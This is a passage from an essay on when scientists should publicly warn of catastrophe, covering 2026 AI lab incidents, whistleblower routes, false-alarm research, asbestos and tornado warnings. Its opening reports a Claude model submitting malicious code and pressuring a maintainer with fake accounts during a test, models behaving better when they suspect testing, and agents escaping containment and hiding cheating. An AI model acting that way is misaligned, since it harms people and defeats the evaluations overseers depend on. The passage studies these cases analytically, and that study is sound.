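The incidents are the firmest evidence behind the warnings. The UK AI Security Institute described one in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that nobody was harmed. Its staff had left the model connected to the internet and disabled its cyber safeguards, so the incident does not show how the model would behave in ordinary use.

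The institute then reran the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When staff separately asked it about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. These results weaken the most comforting explanation, that the model treated the scenario as a game.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The whole improvement could come from recognising tests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an old model attacks in 40% of runs and never suspects a test. A new model attacks in only 16% of runs, but it suspects a test in 60% of them and always behaves well in those. All its attacks then fall in the other 40% of runs, where it attacks 16 times out of 40, the same 40% rate as the old model. Coxon told Axios that models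 now know when people are testing them, and that this had become a daily fact of the work.

### Trends

Mercer and Hansen had a physical theory to guide their projections, whereas AI researchers mostly have a record of rapid improvement and an expectation that it will continue. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently. If models can now do a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, they would be able to do a month's work (about 167 hours) in roughly two and a half years at seven months per doubling, or a year and a half at four. If the labs needed two years to negotiate a slowdown, they would finish before models reached that point only at the slower rate.

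People who expected progress to continue have been right so far. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. But inferring danger from growing ability requires assumptions about what goals the models will have, who will supervise them and whether people can switch them off.

### Personal estimates

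Figures such as Hubinger's 10% depend on those assumptions. He did not publish a calculation, but a researcher could reach a similar number by multiplying four estimated probabilities for the next ten years. The figures below are invented, and each applies only if the steps above it have happened.

| Judgement | Worried researcher | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI surpasses people at nearly every task | 80% | 50% |
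| Its aims conflict with theirs | 60% | 30% |
| People cannot regain control | 50% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 40% | 15% |
| All four | 9.6% | 0.45% |

The two differ by at most a factor of three at each step, but their results differ by a factor of 21. There are no past cases to use to correct either of them. The chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a person using AI to make a weapon.

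Surveys do not solve this. Nolan cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified people losing control of AI as the cause, the figure was 10%. Such an outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the answers must have depended partly on the wording or on who answered each question. Hubinger's estimate is also stronger than it looks beside these figures, because it covers a single decade and the survey set no time limit.

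A poorly supported estimate of risk can still support a decision. Under the rule from the recombinant DNA case, if a precaution would prevent a tenth of the harm, the worried researcher should accept a cost of up to about 1% of the total harm, and the sceptic up to 0.045%. When the harm is the death of everyone, both limits are enormous, so the two should agree on low-cost measures such as incident reports, though they may still disagree about a ban.

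### Critics, and what the warners answer

Many security experts think the incidents call for better security and see no need to discuss extinction. Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg said that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents" and that better practices may be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

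Anthropic's explanation has moved away from Dinaburg's. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it mainly blamed its own operations. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Effective security controls would have stopped these break-ins, so Dinaburg is right about what to do first. But a lab that relies on such controls alone must get every one of them right, while models get better at finding the one it missed. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that 10,000 coordinated agents would eventually find a way through.

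The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to adopt it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, leaving time to correct mistakes, and they fear that drastic controls would concentrate power in a few companies. Elsewhere they have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters have no comparable past events or tested theory to base them on.

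Their second argument is strong, as the table above suggests. The first has a gap, because slow adoption elsewhere does not protect anyone from what happens inside the lab. The models that attacked Hugging Face did damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them, and a lab can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends.

Other critics say that extinction talk serves the companies because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and may persuade governments that only a few rich firms can be trusted with them. After the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that it drew attention to imagined future minds and away from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading false information. The suspicion grew in 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Nolan had reported that the company's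 valuation could approach $2 trillion.

Those giving the warnings cited their own finances to answer the charge that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Benton pointed out that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since before language models made money. Anthropic also acknowledged existential risks in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Companies list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so that acknowledgment is hard to explain as marketing.

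These replies give good reason to think that the researchers who issued the warnings are sincere, but not that they are right, and a company can still benefit from a sincere employee's fear. The replies also don't answer the complaint that present harms are being neglected, although reporting rules like those Benton wants would cover many of those harms too.

### What followed

Several of the companies' changes came before the autumn warnings, so it is hard to credit Coxon with those changes. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents about a week apart in the summer, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to PBS. Nolan reports that they also took steps to pause training while they investigated, partly because of the employees' July letter. Incidents that the companies had to explain seem to have influenced them more than anyone's estimate of the risk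 of extinction did.

Officials responded mostly with statements. In the week of Coxon's post, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, demanded "cast-iron guarantees" (Fortune, 2026). On 23 September Bengio briefed the UN Security Council. He began by describing how AI agents had already escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, gave similar speeches. In October Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international regulator and for companies to disclose AI breaches publicly (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Bengio wrote that month that he did not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies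 were asking for it.

Polls show widespread fear of AI, but much of it predates Coxon's post. In October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A week after the post, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63% feared AI could do so. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. These figures do not form a trend, because being concerned about an outcome is different from thinking it likely.

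YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Three years of news separate the two polls, so one resignation cannot explain the change. But an issue that had not divided liberals and conservatives in 2023 was becoming partisan, as the argument over laboratory accidents did after 2020. Americans agreed more on remedies. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

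### Routes between silence and the press

An employee who is worried about a model has options between saying nothing and writing to 150 million people, but until 2024 those options were poor. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and told former staff that it would not enforce the terms. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks.

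In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, tolerate criticism, and let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. If those channels failed, they wanted employees to be free to publicly reveal confidential information about risks, though they accepted that staff should otherwise protect trade secrets.

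California turned part of this into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so Coxon, who trained models, probably would not have qualified. A lab may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers that the lab's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the lab has broken the act. The act does not protect anyone who goes to the press. The largest labs must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

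Since November 2025 the European Union's AI Office has accepted anonymous, encrypted reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who make them. The law also protects people who go public if officials failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. An employee in San Francisco may find this protection hard to use, and it does not cover warnings about dangers that break no rule.

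| Route | Who can use it | What they can reveal | Who hears it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resigning and speaking | Anyone | Opinions and public facts, but no trade secrets | Everyone |
| SB 53 | Staff who handle the risk of serious incidents | Confidential evidence of catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Managers, state and federal authorities |
| EU channel | People who learned of a breach through their work | Confidential evidence that a lab broke the AI Act | The AI Office, and sometimes the public |
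| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts whom a lab admits | Their findings, apart from what the lab redacts | Everyone |

The last and newest route is independent evaluation. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators can check the sort of claim that Mills's sources made, for instance that a model writes false accounts of its reasoning, without anyone having to leak anything. The weakness is that each company chose its evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them.

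Employees who go outside these routes risk dismissal. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information these three had mishandled mattered a great deal. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes both statements. Until OpenAI says what kind of information it was, its other employees have to guess which disclosures could get them dismissed.

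### Telling the code-makers first

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used coordinated disclosure to handle a different danger. They had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and had informed the US government. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research. On 5 December they published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, in which they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

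The public learned that weaknesses existed but not where. Withholding the details fits the earlier threshold for information hazards, since they would help attackers as much as defenders. The announcement alone gives attackers only a reason to look, though they may well do so. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. Outsiders must also take the words "no immediate threat" on trust. The agency that heard first has mixed interests, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

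Coordinated disclosure works when somebody else can repair the fault, as when engineers replace a weak code after learning about it. No outside engineer can repair a model that deceives its developers, and the private warning would go to the lab whose conduct is in question. An employee with such a concern needs an evaluator or a regulator who can overrule the lab.

### Warning about one's own work

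Like AI researchers, Berg's biologists and the mirror-life scientists warned about their own research, but they could stop it by agreeing among themselves. AI researchers work for companies that compete for customers and investors, so one who stops is easy to replace. DuPont called the ozone theory unproven, whereas the heads of the leading AI labs mostly accept the warning. They have signed a statement about the risk of extinction and asked the Security Council for a slower pace, but they say they cannot stop alone. More evidence of danger will not get the companies to stop, because the obstacle is what each one expects the others to do.

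Equity complicates the testimony further. Rowland owned no stake in spray cans, but a lab employee may hold shares worth millions, which is a reason to stay quiet before a share sale and to play down problems afterwards. Someone who has already sold is freer to be candid, but also to be careless. Commenters quoted by 凤凰网 suggested that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should state how many shares they hold and have sold. This is a fair request, which Coxon largely met. Disclosure would be at least as useful from people who stay and offer reassurance.

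Confidentiality makes the greatest difference. When Marsden announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth, colleagues at another institution had the measurements and refuted him within hours. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could check in the same way whether the claims of November 2026 were exaggerated or too mild. Benton wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. If the labs keep their strongest models for internal use, as some of Mills's sources propose, customers and university researchers will not be able to test them. News of a failure would then have to come from the company, from the evaluators it admits, or from an employee willing to lose their job over it.

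## What early and late warnings cost

The history of one warning can show that a scientist lost a job or a company lost a market, but not how often warnings prove false or what people usually lose by waiting. Researchers have tried to measure the losses from early and late warnings, mostly for storms, consumer products and industrial materials, because there have been enough warnings about those hazards to study.

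### How many alarms were false

Opponents of precaution argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases where someone had made this complaint in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The chapter expanded on a 2007 article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The editors of the first volume had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

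Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken mandatory action and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The table shows how many cases in their published list received each verdict.

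| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Ozone depletion and global warming were among the supposed false alarms that turned out to be real risks. The four cases that Hansen and Tickner confirmed as false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu programme of 1976, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force.

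Four of the 88 cases, or about 5%, were false alarms, but that figure depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If all the unsettled cases and all the alarms that regulators ignored were also false, the total would be 47, or just over half. The 88 cases came from critics of regulation, mostly from a few books, so neither figure is the share of all warnings that prove false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", meaning real dangers that governments neglected. But they did not count the neglected dangers in the same way, and the Agency had chosen its examples of neglected dangers itself.

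The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that Hansen and Tickner's criteria would have counted false alarms as real risks. He objected that they called some risks real because nobody knew of a safe dose, or because regulators had deliberately assumed the worst about exposure. Their list of real risks does include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators class as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

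In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, on the basis of 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was linked to autism. Large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner list the scare among cases where regulators never acted. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network criticized their treatment of it, but the listing is correct, since health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. British parents still had fewer children vaccinated. A scientist deciding whether to go public has to count that kind of harm, which a review of government regulation leaves out.

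### The swine flu programme

The 1976 programme is the only one of the four upheld cases known to have killed people. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. In March the government's leading flu experts unanimously advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. The feared pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It struck one vaccinated person in every 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, 40 million people would have 200 to 400 cases if vaccinated and fewer than 40 if not.

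The vaccinations, lawsuits and compensation cost about $224 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, it was justified under the precaution rule from the recombinant DNA case as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 11%. Experts could reasonably have put the probability higher, because every new flu strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic.

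Even so, they could have made the vaccine and stored it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, as one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested. The committee never properly discussed this in its meeting. Stockpiling risked vaccinating people too late, as happened in 1957, when a pandemic arrived after only a quarter of the doses had been given. But it would have spared people the side effects of a vaccine they turned out not to need.

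### Whether people stop listening

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them a good test of whether people learn to ignore warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. After adjusting for other factors, such as a tornado's strength, they found that false-alarm shares one standard deviation higher were associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries.

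They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by warning of more tornadoes and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms and missing more tornadoes. This would be expected if the forecasters' threshold for warning was already close to optimal. The study is observational, though, so places with many false alarms may have been deadlier for reasons not included in the model. There was also no data on what people did when they heard a warning.

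Surveys have given mixed results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions, although they did not believe false alarms were more common there.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice both the mistakes and the danger. But the typical respondent lived in a county where almost nine in ten warnings had been false, and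 about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false, so the surveys could reveal little about places where warnings are usually right. They also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done.

An experiment avoids both problems. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, but leaving icy roads untreated cost much more. The researchers varied how often a computer advised salting when no frost came. With 354 participants, they found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference.

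Telling participants the probability of frost helped more. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This supports Roulston and Smith's case for probabilistic forecasts, because someone told there is a 30% chance of frost has less reason to feel deceived if none comes. However, the participants risked only small sums in a game and learned within seconds whether each warning had been right.

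### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in insulation, brakes and cement. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen). *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the Agency's first volume on late lessons, traces the warnings in Britain back to 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope.

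A year later, a 33-year-old asbestos worker told the London physician Montague Murray that all ten people in his workroom when he started had died except him. It is unclear from Murray's words, which Gee and Greenberg quote, whether the patient was one of the ten. In 1906 Murray told a government inquiry that factories were now trying to control the dust, and nobody checked the story of the deaths. That same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

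The British government commissioned a proper study only in 1928. It found asbestosis in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the job, and dust rules followed in 1931. Officials prosecuted only two companies under those rules before 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, and he published the result although the company's directors tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, 45 of them in people exposed to asbestos, including children who had played on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease. Britain banned the last form of asbestos in 1999. Mines elsewhere still produced 1.3 million tonnes of asbestos in 2023, according to OSHwiki.

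Gee and Greenberg partly blame what they call the "latency lacuna". Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1950. Doctors can't measure the cancer risk of the new conditions until at least 1970, and by then the factory has probably reduced the dust again. The company can always say that the known victims worked in worse conditions than today's, and nobody can measure the risk of today's conditions for another 20 years. Global warming involves a similar delay because the ocean heats up slowly.

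Deane's early warning appeared in an annual report that officials and politicians read. Most of the later harm therefore came from people who failed to act on warnings, rather than from scientists who kept quiet. Reaching a wider audience might have helped sooner. In 1982 Yorkshire Television showed a two-hour film about Alice Jefferson, who had mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. Doll called the programme unscientific and emotional, but the government responded by carrying out recommendations it had received three years earlier, and in 1984 it set stricter dust limits.

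### Putting a price on delay

To estimate what a delay cost, economists compare what happened with what would have happened if the government had acted sooner. They need to know how many people the hazard harmed, how many of them earlier action would have protected, and what value to put on protecting each person.

Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos cancers in the European Union over about 35 years. They value each life at €1 million, a common figure in transport studies, which puts the cost of the deaths in the higher forecast at €400 billion. Such values usually come from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay €10 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay €1 million to prevent one expected death.

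Only part of the €400 billion is due to delay, because even a prompt ban would have come too late for some victims. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases, or about 1,200 for each year of delay. It would also have saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. If the same share of the European deaths was avoidable, delay accounts for roughly €260 billion of the €400 billion.

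The Dutch figures come from a study for Greenpeace, which had an interest in a high number. They also depend on how quickly builders could have switched to other materials. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. A full account would subtract the benefits of asbestos, which prevented fires and improved brakes.

The estimated cost of future harm also depends on the discount rate, because economists usually count a loss for less the later it comes. If they value a death at €1 million, a death 40 years from now counts as about €307,000 today at a rate of 3% a year, or €672,000 at 1%. Someone deciding in 1965 whether to ban asbestos could have more than halved the apparent benefit by choosing 3% instead of 1%. Gee and Greenberg's sum includes no discounting.

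Estimates can also miss whole categories of harm. The European Environment Agency points out that CFCs also warm the climate, so failing to act on them would have cost considerably more than people first believed. It recommends giving lower and upper estimates, since even the lower one is often enough to justify acting.

### Blame for the person who warns

Rowland lost lecture invitations for a decade over a warning that proved correct. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether people expect blame for warnings that don't come true, and whether that expectation keeps them quiet.

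In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a new virus that would kill millions. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who would be named rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 on average, and those who would stay anonymous rated theirs at 5.25. Those who would be named also expected more blame, at 4.12 compared with 2.90.

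In another study, 539 participants considered two storms with almost the same expected death toll, one with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and one with a 99% chance of killing a million. They feared more blame for warning about the unlikely storm than about the likely one, and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn about it anonymously. In a similar study, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, smaller one (3.56 versus 2.96).

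These fears are realistic. People, including judges and lawyers, mistakenly considered the decision to warn about a risk less justified when the risk did not materialise. Participants were more willing to speak if others had already warned or if there was objective evidence. They also blamed someone less for a mistaken warning, and trusted that person more, if the person had said the danger was unlikely.

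The effects are modest, and all the choices were hypothetical. Even participants who would be named rated their willingness to warn above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers told participants that decision-makers would take an anonymous warning seriously. Real officials may not, because they can't check an unnamed person's expertise or motives. Anonymity works better when a trusted organisation knows who the expert is and vouches for them.

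### Whether doubt and advocacy lower trust

Many scientists fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on topics such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

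*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people from several countries in the main experiment. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. Vague statements that the figure was uncertain could lower both. A scientist therefore risks less trust by writing "between 5% and 20%" than by writing "there is considerable uncertainty". But these experiments mostly used ordinary statistics with fairly narrow ranges, so they don't show how people would react to an estimate that runs from one in a thousand to one in three.

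Scientists also have to revise their estimates, as Rowland and Molina did in 1976. The pandemic study *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (2021) found that drawing attention to changes in official advice made people think less of the experts. A short notice that advice would probably change with new evidence prevented this. Scientists can easily add such a notice to a first warning.

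Recommending a policy seems less risky than many scientists believe. In a 2017 experiment, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one post by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, while others called for action or for a specific policy. The scientist's credibility suffered only when he urged building more nuclear power stations, apparently because people objected to that policy and not to advocacy in general. Since each participant saw only one post, the experiment can't show what years of campaigning would do.

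Scientists lose more trust when they take a political side. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed invented profiles of academics with different political posts to 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists. Participants found the neutral academics the most credible, and they trusted the academic and the research less as the posts became more partisan in either direction. A scientist can probably ask for a ban on spray cans without losing much trust, but should avoid presenting it as one party's cause.

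Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested messages about AI by showing headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which concerned them more throughout. This is evidence against the complaint that extinction warnings distract readers from present problems. The experiments did not test how legislators or journalists divide their limited time, and reading a headline is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage.

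### From storms to catastrophes without precedent

People in tornado country hear many warnings from one agency about one danger, and soon find out whether each was right. Hardly anyone hears 20 warnings from the same scientist about a global catastrophe. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be weaker for such warnings, because people have no chance to get used to ignoring them. Or it may be stronger, if people treat all scientists who warn of catastrophe as one group and trust a virologist less because of the 1998 asteroid retraction. No experiment cited here tests either possibility, so we can't use the tornado results to estimate how much credibility a scientist would lose after one false alarm about a catastrophe.

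Hansen and Tickner's claim that governments can quickly notice and reverse needless regulation also applies poorly to mirror bacteria. It was true of recombinant DNA, because biologists could run tests and relax the rules within a few years. A needless ban on mirror bacteria might last indefinitely, because the decisive test would require making them.

The method for pricing delay also fails at this scale. At €1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost €8,000 trillion, around 80 times what the world produces in a year. The €1 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small personal risks, but nobody could pay 80 years of world income to avoid a catastrophe. The total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

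The findings on blame and trust are easier to apply, because many of those experiments concerned single, unfamiliar events or how to present a number. But the participants had nothing at stake, and real warnings also face well-funded opponents, as Rowland and Doll both found.

worldspiritsockpuppet suggests judging people who warn of unlikely dangers by scoring their whole record, instead of mocking each danger that fails to appear. This is sensible for weather forecasters but very slow for catastrophes. Suppose a scientist gives separate warnings and puts each danger at 10%. Even if every estimate is right, there is a 35% chance that none of the first ten dangers will materialise. It would take 29 warnings without a single disaster before the record became surprising at the usual 5% level, and 299 if each estimate was 1%. No scientist will ever give that many.

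A warning can be tested sooner if scientists also predict early signs of the danger. John Mercer did this in 1978 when he named the ice shelves he expected to break up first, but the first large collapse that supported his prediction came 17 years later.

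## Criteria for going public, tested on the cases

A scientist who suspects a catastrophe has to decide whether to speak without waiting 17 years to see whether an ice shelf breaks up. Climate scientists, philosophers and legal scholars have published advice that scientists can use before the outcome is known. Most of it helps with one part of the decision, such as how to phrase a warning or how much evidence to demand, and is misleading when applied to the other parts.

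### Honest and effective

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who had helped to scale down the nuclear winter forecasts, spent the summer of 1988 answering reporters who asked whether the greenhouse effect had caused the American drought. In his editorial *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) wrote that scientists faced a "double ethical bind". They should tell their audience every doubt and caveat, but they also want to prevent harm, and a twenty-second television item that reaches 50 million people has no room for caveats. He had no formula for balancing the two. He feared that if the summer of 1989 was cold and wet, climate scientists would lose the public's interest and some of their credibility.

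Schneider made the same point to *Discover* magazine in 1989, and opponents often quoted his remark about offering "scary scenarios". They usually left out the end, where he hoped scientists would be both honest and effective. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon claimed Schneider had advised scientists to stretch the truth, which he had never said. Schneider replied that scientists should find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back up short statements with articles and books that contain the caveats. He also wanted them to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a value choice.

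Rowland and Molina followed the second remedy when they brought a 150-page report to their press conference. Sagan did not, because his *Parade* article came out eight weeks before the paper. But a longer document can't correct a short statement that people misread, so the sentence that reporters will quote has to be accurate by itself. Hansen's testimony kept his 99 percent figure separate from his claim about the cause, but the *New York Times* combined them within a day. The bind is also less severe than Schneider thought, since later experiments found that giving a numerical range reduces trust in a speaker only slightly.

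For *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues interviewed people who had publicised nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. They advise scientists to avoid extreme scenarios and to present the danger as one people can reduce. Sagan would have done better with a middle scenario. The publicity also led NASA to threaten to withdraw research funding from the three of his co-authors who worked there. But a middle scenario can leave out the main danger, as the 2007 sea-level range did. Scientists can give both the likely case and the worst case, with a probability for each.

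The ethicist Dennis Thompson thinks professionals have a duty to warn about climate change. In *The Professional Ethics of Witnessing Professionals* (2020), he says they can misuse their authority by oversimplifying, overstating the consensus, ignoring their own conflicts of interest or speaking beyond their expertise. Hansen spoke beyond his expertise when he explained the pressure patterns behind the drought, and Cohen said nothing at Asilomar about his patent application. Both could have avoided these faults without weakening the warning.

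### Advocates and brokers

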